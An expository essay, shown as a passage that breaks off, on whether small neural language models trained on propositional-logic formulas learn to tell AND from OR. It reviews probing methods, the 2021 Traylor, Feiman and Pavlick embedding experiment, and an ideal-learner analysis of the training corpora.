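# Using formal languages to test what neural language models represent: the case of AND and OR

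## Background: logical operators and what it means for a model to represent them

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as the formulas of propositional logic or the programs of a programming language. Researchers use these languages to test whether a neural network trained on text learns what symbols mean or only where they occur. The logical words AND and OR are unusually well suited to this test because either can appear wherever the other can. They differ only in their truth conditions, which are the assignments of true and false to the variables that make a sentence true. The conjunction-disjunction problem is the question of whether a model represents this difference, and whether a given test could show that it does. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) studied this question using small networks they had trained only on formulas.

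### Models, vectors and probes

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token comes next in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in logic, a single symbol. The network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity the network learns as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible token given all the tokens before it.

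The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The embedding of ∨, the usual sign for OR, is the vector the network has learned for that token, and it is the same in every sentence. The network's layers then mix this vector with those of the surrounding tokens. The resulting vector at each position is called a hidden state, and it depends on context. For example, once the network has processed "p ∨ q", the hidden state at q can contain information about p and ∨. A difference between AND and OR may appear in the embeddings, the hidden states or both, so the two need separate tests.

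A probe is a small classifier, or a simple distance rule, that is separate from the network being studied. A researcher applies it to the frozen network's vectors to recover some property, such as whether the sentence contained AND or OR.

### The truth tables

Propositional logic has variables (p, q, r), each true or false, and operators that build longer sentences out of shorter ones. NOT (¬) takes one sentence, while AND (∧) and OR (∨) take two. OR is inclusive here, so "p ∨ q" is also true when both p and q are true.

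| p | q | p ∧ q | p ∨ q | ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

Grammar alone distinguishes NOT from the other operators, because NOT stands in front of one sentence while the others stand between two. AND and OR share the same position, and their truth tables agree on half the rows, since both yield true when both parts are true and false when both parts are false. They differ only when exactly one part is true, in which case AND yields false and OR yields true.

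AND and OR give different results only when exactly one input is true, so a network that computed AND wherever it should compute OR would still score 50 per cent on a test that drew the four rows of the truth table equally often. In longer sentences the difference can be smaller still. For example, (p ∧ q) ∨ r and (p ∨ q) ∨ r differ in only two of eight rows, where r is false and exactly one of p and q is true.

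A test also needs the rows where the two operators agree, because the mixed rows can't catch a network that relies on the symbol alone. A network that ignores the variables and answers "true" whenever the sentence contains ∨ and "false" whenever it contains ∧ gets every mixed row right. It is wrong only on "p ∧ q" with both parts true and on "p ∨ q" with both parts false.

AND and OR also mirror each other. Exchange true with false everywhere, in the inputs and in the result, and the table of AND becomes the table of OR, and the other way round. This is the law of duality. An electronic gate gives an example. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If "high" stands for true, the gate computes AND. If "high" stands for false, the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is OR. The wiring is the same in both cases. (NOT comes through the exchange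 unchanged.)

### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. In everyday speech, language is related to the speaker's communicative intent, and they write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. They also define conventional meaning, which an expression keeps across all its contexts of use. They leave open how to represent conventional meanings, but require that they have an interpretation, for instance a way to check their truth against a model of the world. The truth conditions of a logical formula fit this description well.

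A text corpus contains only the left-hand members of the pairs, so a learner trained on it has no signal from which to learn the relation, however much text it sees. Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate one of two correspondents, but cannot help when the other needs a weapon against a bear. Their Java example is closer to logic, because they take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, much as the meaning of a formula is a function from assignments to truth values. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample runs, and then asking it to execute a program. They call this test ridiculous because the training data leave out what it demands.

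Colleagues of Bender and Koller objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state a function's expected output for a particular input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner might get at the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests, which they count as partial grounding. Someone could likewise write the truth values of p and q next to each formula in a corpus, but a network that predicts strings would process them as just more symbols.

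The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, and Bender and Koller exempt training data that label one sentence as following from another. Commercial chatbots are trained further on example answers and human rankings, as Millière and Buckner describe, so the argument does not apply to them directly. It does apply to a small network trained only on formulas.

Traylor and colleagues reply that nobody can settle the matter a priori, because meaning affects form. Speakers who avoid contradicting themselves will never write "p ∧ ¬p", but they may well write "p ∨ ¬p". In their text, ∧ and ∨ therefore appear in different contexts, even though the grammar allows both in the same places. Experiments are needed to test whether a given network learns this difference.

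That reply seems right, but it establishes less than it may appear to. A model could learn that ∧ and ∨ behave differently in text without learning that ∧ is the one that needs both parts to be true. Bender and Koller could accept that models learn this difference in behavior without giving up their thesis, since they already grant that language models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. How much of a truth table such a reflection can contain remains an open question.

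Another reply is that meaning need not lie outside language. On conceptual role theories, a word gets its meaning from the inferences it is used in. Logical words fit this view best. For example, p follows from "p ∧ q" but not from "p ∨ q". Millière and Buckner point out that it is hard to derive truth conditions from purely syntactic roles, and that it is unclear whether the correlations a network learns from next-token prediction amount to inferential roles.

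### What "the model represents OR" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the verb "represent". In machine learning, people often call any internal state of a network a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stricter and looser senses of the word by whether a state merely carries information, carries it in a form that a system could use, or affects what the system does. It does not rank these senses, since each serves a different research purpose. For the conjunction-disjunction problem, three claims need different evidence: that a researcher can decode the operator from the network's state, that the network uses this information, and that the state means OR.

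**Decoding.** Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information a state carries as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Here H(X) measures how surprising the value of X is on average, and H(X|Y) how surprising it remains to someone who knows Y. A state carries information about a feature when this quantity is above zero. This condition is very easy to meet for the question "did the sentence contain ∧ or ∨?" because the symbol is in the input. Even an untrained network meets it if it assigns different random vectors to the two symbols. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the more general point that, under a mild assumption, a network's context-dependent vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

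A more demanding target is the truth of what a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses probes to try to recover from a network's vectors whether propositions such as "the chest is empty" are true, false or undetermined after a short passage. The equivalent for logic is whether "p ∨ q" is true, given earlier text that gives the truth values of p and q. The string also determines the answer here, but a reader has to compute it, so the format of the information matters. Baker and colleagues draw a comparison with the retina, whose output contains an object's identity but not in a form that a linear decoder can extract.

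AND and OR are too easy for this comparison to help much. Count true as 1 and false as 0, and give ∨ the value 1 and ∧ the value 0. The sentence is then true exactly when the values of p, q and the operator add up to at least 2. If the network's state encodes these three values linearly, a linear probe can compute the sum itself, even if the network never did.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. To show that a network uses information, a researcher has to change its internal state and observe the effect on the output.

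Suppose a network classifies a sentence as true or false under a given assignment. A researcher runs it on "p ∧ q", then replaces the state that carries the operator with the corresponding state from a run on "p ∨ q" under the same assignment. If the network uses that state as an operator, its answers should flip on the rows where p and q differ and stay the same on the others. If they flip on all four rows, the state was serving as a cue for "true" or "false" regardless of the variables. Either result shows that the state affects the answers, but the pattern across rows is needed to identify its role. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between a component's causal relevance and its causal role. They also warn that other parts of a network can compensate for the loss of a component, which makes any effect harder to interpret.

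In practice, a probe can decode a concept from a model's internal state even when the model doesn't use it. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) trained probes on image models to detect component concepts such as shape and layout. The models passed tests of whether changes in an image led to the right changes in label, and of whether a probe could find the same concept across different images. They failed the causal test, which checked whether removing a concept from the internal state damaged only the predictions that depend on it. But the method used to remove concepts handled only linear information, and the main experiments stopped after its first step, so this failure is weak evidence that the models didn't use the concepts.

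**Meaning.** Even a state that passes such a test might represent something other than OR. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the general question of what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Similarly, a state might represent the truth function OR, the written symbol ∨, or "this sentence is probably true", because "p ∨ q" is true three times in four if all four rows of its truth table are equally likely.

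Many philosophers explain representation in terms of the possibility of error. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for a pattern of activity to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. For example, a network might misrepresent AND as OR. Given "p ∧ q" with only one of p and q true, it answers "true". A probe classifies its internal state as OR, and when the researcher shifts that state towards AND, the answer becomes "false". Millière and Buckner describe the same test for grammatical number, and add that it presupposes a standard of correctness that the intervention cannot supply.

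(Despite the name, the conjunction-disjunction problem is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem" about mental content, which concerns why a frog's neural state that flies and sometimes bees set off should mean FLY and not FLY-OR-BEE.)

One source for the standard is a state's function, meaning what the state is supposed to do. Evolution can fix functions in animals, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that learning and design can fix them too. The training task therefore matters a lot for a model of logic. If a network learned by giving correct truth values, treating OR as AND was a mistake during its training. But a network that learned only to continue strings was trained to predict symbols, and a further argument is needed to show that this gives it a function concerning truth.

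Yetman's conditions for representation are less demanding. He offers them as sufficient, and they include robust behaviour related to the feature but not success. For example, a person who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round gets lost but still has a map of Toronto. By that standard, a network could represent OR even if it reliably gave wrong answers about it. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent only features of text or also features of the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further and finds strong evidence, on several leading theories, that large language models have internal states that represent the world.

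*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives another account, in which the content of a state is, at least in some cases, its causal role as a variable in a more abstract model of the computation. Duality complicates this account because the causal facts about the voltage gate are the same whether we describe it as AND or as OR. Causal role can therefore distinguish the two only if something else fixes which output counts as true.

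### Why researchers use formal languages

The difference in truth conditions between "and" and "or" is hard to isolate in English. "Or" often suggests "but not both", "and" often suggests "and then", and the two words appear in different contexts in ordinary prose, so a network can tell them apart for reasons that have little to do with logic. In propositional logic, a program can compute a sentence's truth table, so the right answer is not in dispute. Using a formal language also lets researchers control the whole training text, so they can add or remove one clue to an operator's meaning while holding the grammar fixed.

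Controlling the text also addresses contamination. A large model trained on web text may have seen the test questions, or near copies of them, during training. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers studying whether models can recombine familiar words and structures use synthetic data for this reason, since it lets them decide exactly how the test differs from the training data. But Bender and Koller warn that the sentences in artificial tasks may look nothing like natural text. A result on a small network trained on formulas also does not automatically apply to a large model trained on the web.

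The approach predates today's large language models. In *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) generated artificial data from a logical grammar and trained tree-structured networks to identify relations such as entailment and contradiction. The networks generalised well in all three simulated experiments. Unlike a language model trained on formulas alone, however, they received the correct logical relation as a label, which in Bender and Koller's terms is already more than form.

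## The 2021 experiment on the embeddings of AND and OR

Unlike Bowman and colleagues, Traylor and colleagues trained their networks only to continue formulas and then checked whether the embeddings of AND and OR had separated.

In the 2021 experiment, form is the string of symbols and meaning is the truth conditions. A corpus counts as semantically transparent to the degree that a model trained on it learns to separate differences of form that affect truth conditions from those that do not. The experiment tested which ways of producing a corpus make it more transparent, and whether any of them is enough for a model to tell AND from OR.

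### The language

The grammar has one rule with four options:

S → (S ∧ S) | (S ∨ S) | (¬S) | variable

A sentence (S) is one of 5,000 variables, the negation of a sentence, or two sentences joined by ∧ or ∨. To generate a sentence, a program starts from S and keeps applying this rule until no S is left.

Unusually, each operator has five synonymous symbols. AND can be written as any of ∧₁ to ∧₅, and OR and NOT also have five symbols each. A typical short sentence is (p ∧₃ (¬₄q)), which is true exactly when p is true and q is false. The corpus doesn't mark which symbols are synonyms, so a network starts out with 15 unrelated operator symbols.

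Training starts from random vectors, so any two symbols end up with somewhat different embeddings, and the distance between one ∧ and one ∨ would mean little on its own. The synonyms provide a baseline for comparison. If a network has learned the difference in meaning, ∧₁ should be more similar to ∧₂ than to ∨₁.

Each corpus has 100,000 sentences for training and another 1,000 for validation. In three of the four corpora, the program draws sentences at random. The chance that a sentence grows from nesting depth d − 1 to depth d is 0.85ᵈ, or 85 per cent for the first level, 72 per cent for the second and 61 per cent for the third. The program also draws the number of distinct variables in a sentence from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with parameter 2 and zero excluded.

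The sentences are therefore fairly long but contain few distinct variables. With no constraint beyond grammar, the average sentence has 28.5 symbols, including 7.4 operators and 6.2 occurrences of variables, but only 2.3 different variables. This repetition matters because a sentence can contradict itself only if a variable occurs more than once.

### The four corpora

The corpora correspond to four assumptions about how speakers choose what to say. The examples here leave out the synonym numbers.

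| Corpus | What the speaker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Produce a grammatical sentence | (p ∧ (¬p)) |
| Truthfulness | Produce a sentence that some assignment makes true | (p ∨ (¬p)) |
| Informativity | Produce the shortest sentence that is true in two chosen worlds and false in two others | (q ∨ r) |
| Explicit Grounding | Do the same as for Truthfulness, then state truth values that make the sentence true | (p ∧ (¬q)), then a separator, then p T q F |

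The Syntactic and Truthfulness corpora differ only by a filter. For the Truthfulness corpus, the program uses a satisfiability checker to discard sentences that no assignment makes true, such as (p ∧ (¬p)).

Informativity is more complicated. A world here is one assignment of true and false to the variables. Suppose the speaker wants to distinguish the two worlds in which p is true and exactly one of q and r is true from the two worlds in which q and r are both false. No single variable, negated or not, does this. For instance, p is also true in one of the worlds the speaker wants to rule out, and q is false in one of the worlds the speaker wants to single out. The shortest sentence that works is (q ∨ r).

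Traylor and colleagues also tried smaller sets of worlds. With one target world and two alternatives, all 100,000 sentences fell into six templates. OR appeared only in the template ¬(p ∨ q), while AND never stood directly inside a negation. With two targets and one alternative, the pattern was the same but with AND and OR swapped, as duality predicts. The researchers left these corpora out of the main results because the sentences were so simple and similar. That seems wise, since a network could have told AND from OR just by checking for a ¬ in front of the bracket.

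Explicit Grounding puts the truth values of the variables next to each formula. The program picks them at random from the assignments that make the formula true, so "p ∧ q" always comes with two Ts, whereas "p ∨ q" can come with any of three combinations. This design was meant to give an upper bound on how transparent a corpus could be, not a realistic picture of how people write.

The idea came from an earlier project, which Traylor, Pavlick and Feiman (2020) presented in workshop slides titled *Transferring Representations of Logical Connectives*. They gave two reasons to doubt that language modelling would produce logical reasoning: a language model has no access to truth assignments, and it is trained only on positive examples. They appended truth values to formulas in that project too, then trained the networks further to judge whether one formula entails another. They described the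 results as negative, inconclusive and dependent on the type of network. For the 2021 experiment, they dropped the entailment task and examined the embeddings directly.

### The networks as language models

The experiment used LSTMs and Transformers, each in two sizes. An LSTM processes a sentence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. In a Transformer, each position can draw directly on every earlier position, which makes it easier to compare a variable with its previous occurrence. The LSTMs had 192,000 and 545,000 weights, and the Transformers 311,000 and 377,000. In all four, most of the weights are in the vectors for the 5,000 variables. Traylor and colleagues used networks this small because larger ones quickly overfitted such regular data. They trained each network on each corpus five times, from different random starting points.

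Before examining the embeddings, they checked that the networks worked as language models by measuring perplexity on held-out sentences. A perplexity of 10 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain about the next symbol as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. They also sampled 1,000 sentences from each trained model and counted how many were well formed and how many were satisfiable, meaning that some assignment makes them true. Each cell below gives the perplexity, then the percentage well formed, then the percentage satisfiable.

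| Corpus | Small LSTM | Medium LSTM | Small Transformer | Medium Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 21.2 / 87.7 / 87.7 | 17.6 / 90.2 / 90.1 | 11.8 / 86.9 / 84.6 | 11.4 / 91.3 / 90.6 |
| Truthfulness | 17.6 / 88.7 / 88.6 | 17.5 / 89.6 / 89.5 | 12.4 / 87.2 / 85.4 | 9.9 / 92.0 / 91.3 |
| Informativity | 21.5 / 99.6 / 99.5 | 20.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 21.7 / 98.4 / 98.2 | 18.1 / 99.5 / 99.5 |
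| Explicit Grounding | 21.2 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 8.3 / 89.3 / 86.8 | 10.3 / 86.2 / 83.1 | 9.1 / 91.7 / 89.8 |

Perplexities in different rows aren't comparable, because some corpora are more predictable than others. The networks clearly learned most of the grammar. The higher figures for Informativity probably reflect its shorter sentences, which average 10.9 symbols. For the other corpora, roughly one sentence in ten was ill formed, but many of these may have been unfinished. In a similar check on the 2020 slides, 14 per cent of a model's samples were unfinished and under half a per cent broke the grammar.

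The difference between the last two figures in a cell is the share of sentences that are grammatical but contradictory. The Medium Transformer produced about seven of these per thousand whether it was trained on the Syntactic corpus or on the Truthfulness corpus, which contains none. Traylor and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks missed the less obvious patterns in the text, such as those that depend on recognising that two symbols are the same.

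That may be right, but satisfiability is a poor measure of whether a network has learned anything about AND and OR. If no variable occurs twice in a sentence, each can be set independently, so the sentence is always satisfiable. A network that never repeated a variable would therefore get a perfect score even if it treated ∧ and ∨ identically. The LSTMs may have rarely repeated variables. Outside Explicit Grounding they produced at most about one contradiction per thousand sentences, even when contradictions had not been filtered out of their training corpus. With Explicit Grounding, where the text after the separator repeats the sentence's variables, the Medium LSTM produced about 25 per thousand. It may have learned to repeat variables, which made contradictions possible, but this is a guess because the published figures don't include how often the networks repeated variables.

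### The nearest-neighbour test

The main test concerns the 15 operator embeddings. The researcher picks one symbol for AND, one for OR and one for NOT as exemplars, then assigns each of the other 12 symbols to the exemplar it most resembles. The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The score is the share of the 12 symbols that are matched to the right exemplar. With five symbols per operator, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to choose the exemplars, and Traylor and colleagues used them all. With five restarts, each pairing of a network with a corpus has 625 scores.

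A nearest-neighbour rule suits this problem better than a trained classifier. The medium-sized networks have 32 numbers in each embedding, and there are only ten symbols for AND and OR together. Barring an unusual arrangement, a linear classifier fitted to ten points in 32 dimensions can split them into any two groups, so it could separate AND from OR perfectly even in the random vectors of an untrained network. The nearest-neighbour rule has nothing to fit, so it can succeed only if the synonyms lie near one another.

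The results should be compared with a different baseline from the one on the main chart, where a dotted line marks chance at 0.33. That figure would be right if the vectors carried no information about the operators, but it is too simple here because the grammar alone distinguishes NOT from AND and OR.

Suppose a network's embeddings reflect this fact and nothing else. Of the 12 symbols to classify, the four NOTs all go to the right exemplar. The eight ANDs and ORs each go to the AND or OR exemplar at random, so on average four of them are right. The total is 8 out of 12, or 0.67, which appears on the chart as twice the chance level even though the network has learned nothing that separates AND from OR.

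More generally, if NOT is always right and x is the accuracy on the AND and OR symbols, then

score = (4 + 8x) / 12

A score of 0.8 is weaker than it looks, because it corresponds to x = 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Traylor and colleagues recognise that nearly all the variation in their scores comes from AND and OR, and their appendix has a second chart that leaves out the results for NOT. That chart is better for studying the conjunction-disjunction problem, and its scores should be compared with 0.5.

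### Which operators came apart

For all four networks, AND and OR were hardest to distinguish after training on the Syntactic corpus and easiest after Explicit Grounding, with the other two corpora in between. A poor result on the Syntactic corpus is expected, and the corpus works as a control, because its grammar treats AND and OR alike and nothing filters the output.

NOT separated from the other operators in nearly all cases (the paper's conclusion has the stronger "every model"). Traylor and colleagues present this as an example of a syntactic difference helping a model differentiate meanings. But it is very weak evidence that the networks represented negation, because a one-place operator that did nothing, so that "∗p" was true whenever p was, would have separated from AND and OR for the same grammatical reason. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025),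 models had the more demanding task of producing an assignment that makes a given formula true. They mostly generalised to unseen patterns, but the results left doubts about whether Transformers can learn negation systematically.

AND and OR separated completely in only one of the 16 pairings, the Small Transformer with Explicit Grounding. Chance does not explain this. There are 126 ways to split ten symbols into two groups of five, so a network that formed two tight groups at random would find the correct ones about once in 126 attempts, and a perfect average requires all five restarts to do so. Traylor and colleagues write in the abstract that no corpus led to models that "definitively differentiate" such symbols, which is a little too negative given this result.

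The other 15 pairings were not all equally bad. The Transformers, but not the LSTMs, did better on the Truthfulness corpus than on the Syntactic one. This is perhaps the most interesting result, because the corpora differ only in that the Truthfulness corpus leaves out contradictions. It supports the claim that meaning affects form in a way a network can detect, at least to some extent.

It also fits poorly with the sampled sentences, in which the Transformers kept producing contradictions. But those counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. The Small Transformer's rate fell from about 23 contradictions per thousand sentences to about 18, which could be a real improvement or sampling noise. A network might also assign contradictions a slightly lower probability and still produce some.

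Informativity did about as well as Truthfulness. The Medium LSTM was a possible exception, but Traylor and colleagues could not confirm that the difference was reproducible. They also warn against a direct comparison because the Informativity sentences are shorter and less diverse. Each operator symbol appears about 16,300 times in that corpus, compared with about 49,000 in the others.

They therefore answer yes to their first question, whether the constraints on a corpus affect how well AND and OR separate, and largely no to whether any corpus is enough. They add that the differences depend on the network as well as the data, which makes semantic transparency an awkward property to assign to a corpus. The same Explicit Grounding corpus was fully transparent for the Small Transformer but not for the Medium one.

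Oddly, the Small Transformer separated AND from OR better than the Medium one, even though the Medium Transformer was the better language model, with lower perplexity on all four corpora. The size of the embeddings may explain this. In a short vector, symbols that behave alike may have to share a direction, whereas a longer vector leaves room for random differences between synonyms. The appendix lists four numbers per embedding for the Small Transformer and 32 for the Medium one, which would fit this explanation. However, a Transformer of the usual design with four-number embeddings would have only about 50,000 weights here, far short of the stated 311,000, so either one of the two figures is wrong or the design is unusual. Short vectors also can't be the whole explanation, because the Small LSTM had four-number embeddings too and did not separate AND from OR completely.

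### Larger corpora and more synonyms

Traylor and colleagues retrained the Medium Transformer on corpora of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 sentences, testing each size with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 variables. None of the nine combinations changed the scores dramatically. This is evidence against blaming the original results on too few sentences (100,000) or too many variables (5,000), though it covers only one network and a 25-fold range of corpus size.

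They also raised the number of synonyms per operator from 5 to 25 and then to 100, and the scores fell. They argue that more synonyms make it harder to generalise. But frequency is a confound, because the total number of operators in the corpus stays the same, so each symbol becomes rarer. In the Syntactic corpus, the average operator symbol appears about 49,700 times with five synonyms, 9,940 times with 25 and 2,490 times with 100.

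The corpus-size test helps separate these explanations. A corpus of 20,000 sentences with five synonyms also contains each symbol about 9,940 times, and the scores held up there. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to account for the drop at 25 synonyms, which favours Traylor and colleagues' explanation. No such comparison is available for 100 synonyms.

The researchers chose the settings for nesting and number of variables in an earlier search over nine combinations, with one training run per combination and only the Explicit Grounding corpus. They report that these settings don't affect their conclusions.

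### How far the result reaches

The experiment measured only one part of the networks' internals, the embeddings. Traylor and colleagues assumed that the difference between AND and OR belongs in the lexicon, as it usually does in formal semantics, but they accept that a network might encode it in a higher layer instead. They call the combined evidence from the embeddings and the generated sentences "suggestive but not confirmational" of a more general negative finding. They also leave open how closely their constraints resemble the way people produce real text and how noise and ambiguity would affect the results.

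A network could fail this test and still distinguish the operators. To treat ∧₁ and ∨₁ differently, it needs their embeddings to differ, but the five AND embeddings don't have to be close together. They could be scattered at random, as long as the first layer maps all five to similar hidden states and maps the five OR embeddings to a different group of similar states. With 32 numbers per embedding, a single linear step is enough to separate the two groups. The embeddings would then score no better than guessing on AND and OR, while the hidden states one layer up would separate them cleanly. Running the same test on the hidden states would have helped to check this.

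A perfect score also can't rule out that the network has swapped the two truth tables, because the labels "AND" and "OR" come from the researcher's choice of exemplars.

Other researchers have sometimes described the result more broadly than this. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, cite it as finding that the link between form and meaning is insufficient for a language model to represent the meanings of words. The experiment measured three operators in networks with fewer than 600,000 weights, and Wu and colleagues got near-perfect results from a much larger network trained on equations between formulas.

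In the abstract on the conference's website, Traylor and colleagues say that they studied "propositional logic and a set of programming languages". The abstract in the published paper doesn't mention programming languages, and the paper reports experiments only on propositional logic, so it isn't evidence about code.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Emergence of Symbolic Structure from Data in Prototype Neural Networks*, Traylor (2024) instead concludes that models' performance depends on how separable the operators are, given their distribution in the data. This attributes less of the poor performance to the networks themselves. If ∧ and ∨ occur in nearly the same contexts, even an ideal learner would have little evidence for telling them apart, and we can't tell from a low score whether a network missed the evidence or had hardly any to use.

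## What text alone can settle about AND and OR

The rules that generated the four 2021 corpora let us work out how much evidence each corpus contained for separating AND from OR. The calculations below, which Traylor and colleagues don't give, assume an ideal learner with unlimited text, so they set a limit on what any network could have learned.

### The signal in each of the 2021 corpora

Suppose that, in the syntactic case, the program chose the AND rule as often as the OR rule, and chose evenly among the five synonyms of each. Then the ten symbols for AND and OR are interchangeable. Swapping ∧₁ and ∨₃ throughout any sentence produces an equally probable sentence, as does any other permutation of the ten symbols. The text therefore gives no information about which symbols are synonyms, and no learner can do better than guess.

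This argument assumes that AND and OR were equally common, but the paper doesn't state the probabilities of the two rules. If AND had been more common, a learner could have told the symbols apart by counting them, without learning anything about truth. The published averages don't rule this out. A sentence always has one more variable occurrence than it has ANDs and ORs combined, so an average of 6.19 variable occurrences implies an average of 5.19 ANDs and ORs, but not how many there were of each. The networks' poor scores on this corpus suggest a fairly even split.

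**Truthfulness.** The filter against contradictions has this effect on the eight ways of joining a or ¬a to a or ¬a:

| | a with a | a with ¬a | ¬a with a | ¬a with ¬a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∧ | kept | dropped | dropped | kept |
| ∨ | kept | kept | kept | kept |

When both variables are the same, the filter drops two strings, both with AND. When they differ, it drops none, so "a ∧ b" and "a ∨ b" remain equally common. To detect the difference between AND and OR, a learner has to recognise repeated variables, either through a general relation of sameness or separately for each of 5,000 variables.

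Longer sentences make the signal even less clear, because the filter applies only to whole sentences. The string (a ∧ ¬a) can still appear inside ((a ∧ ¬a) ∨ b), which is true whenever b is. Negation reverses the pattern, since the filter keeps ¬(a ∧ ¬a) and drops ¬(a ∨ ¬a). A learner therefore has to track the surrounding structure to make full use of the evidence the filter leaves in the text.

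**Explicit Grounding.** If the program picks evenly among the assignments that make a formula true, it marks a as true every time after "a ∧ b" but only two-thirds of the time after "a ∨ b". This difference appears even when no variable occurs twice in the formula.

We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose "a ∧ b" and "a ∨ b" are equally common. A network that ignores the operator should assign probability 2/3 to both variables being true and 1/6 to each of the two mixed assignments, which leaves 1.25 bits of uncertainty. A network that uses the operator has no uncertainty after AND and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits after OR, or 0.79 on average. Telling the operators apart therefore lowers the training loss by an average of 0.46 bits per sentence. For the same two formulas in the Truthfulness corpus, it doesn't lower the loss at all. As this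 difference would suggest, the networks did best with Explicit Grounding.

**Informativity.** Duality makes this corpus the oddest of the four. If we swap ∧ and ∨ in a sentence, the new sentence is true in a world exactly when the old one is false in the opposite world, where every variable has the other truth value. So if the old sentence is the shortest one that is true in two target worlds and false in two alternatives, the new sentence is the shortest solution to a mirrored task, which replaces each of the four worlds with its opposite and switches the targets with the alternatives.

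If the program drew the worlds evenly, the mirrored task was as likely as the original. If it also chose evenly between equally short sentences, swapping AND and OR throughout leaves the distribution of the corpus unchanged. In the smaller corpora that Traylor and colleagues set aside, the mirrored templates have nearly equal counts, with 27,047 for "a ∧ b" and 27,236 for "a ∨ b", and 21,338 for "¬(a ∨ b)" and 21,392 for "¬(a ∧ b)".

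Yet the networks separated AND from OR about as well on Informativity as on Truthfulness. This is possible because the symmetry swaps all five ANDs with all five ORs at once, so a learner can still discover that there are two groups. A sentence that joins three variables by AND alone is never the shortest, because each of the two alternative worlds makes at least one of the variables false, so one or two of them are enough to rule out both worlds. The mirrored argument excludes three variables joined by OR alone. But (a ∧ b) ∨ c is sometimes the shortest sentence. So whenever a sentence in this corpus joins three variables without negation, one operator is an AND and the other is an OR.

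A learner that noticed this could sort the ten symbols perfectly and still have no way of finding out which group was AND.

The Truthfulness corpus lacks this symmetry because its speakers avoid contradictions but not tautologies, which are sentences that every assignment makes true. People usually have little reason to say "a or not a" either. If the program had filtered out both kinds, exchanging AND and OR would again have left the corpus unchanged, because the exchange swaps contradictions and tautologies. A learner could still sort the operators into two groups. For example, the program would drop (a ∧₁ b) ∧₂ ¬a as a contradiction and (a ∨₁ b) ∨₂ ¬a as a tautology, but would keep the versions that mix AND with OR.

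### Entailment from sentence probabilities

A text of several sentences gives more evidence about meaning than a list of unrelated formulas. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the speaker, the probabilities of sentence sequences can determine which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every world where the first is. An ideal language model is one that has learned the exact probability of every text.

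The simplest speaker they consider is "uniformly truthful". This speaker lives in one world and keeps picking at random from the sentences that are true there, with repeats allowed. The options include a symbol that ends the text, which counts as true everywhere. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Merrill and colleagues prove that

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

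A speaker who has just truthfully said x can always say x again. If y is true in every world where x is true, the speaker is just as likely to say y as to repeat x. But if x is true and y is false in even one world, speakers in that world can repeat x but can't say y, so p(xy) is smaller than p(xx).

A tiny language shows how this treats AND and OR. It has only the sentences a, b, a ∧ b and a ∨ b, plus the end symbol. Its four worlds are equally likely.

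| World | What the speaker can say | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both true | a, b, a ∧ b, a ∨ b, end | 1/5 |
| only a true | a, a ∨ b, end | 1/3 |
| only b true | b, a ∨ b, end | 1/3 |
| neither true | end | 1 |

A speaker can say "a ∧ b" only in the first world. The probability of saying "a ∧ b" and then "a" is therefore ¼ × ⅕ × ⅕ = 0.010, which is also the probability of saying "a ∧ b" twice. Because these probabilities are equal, a ∧ b entails a.

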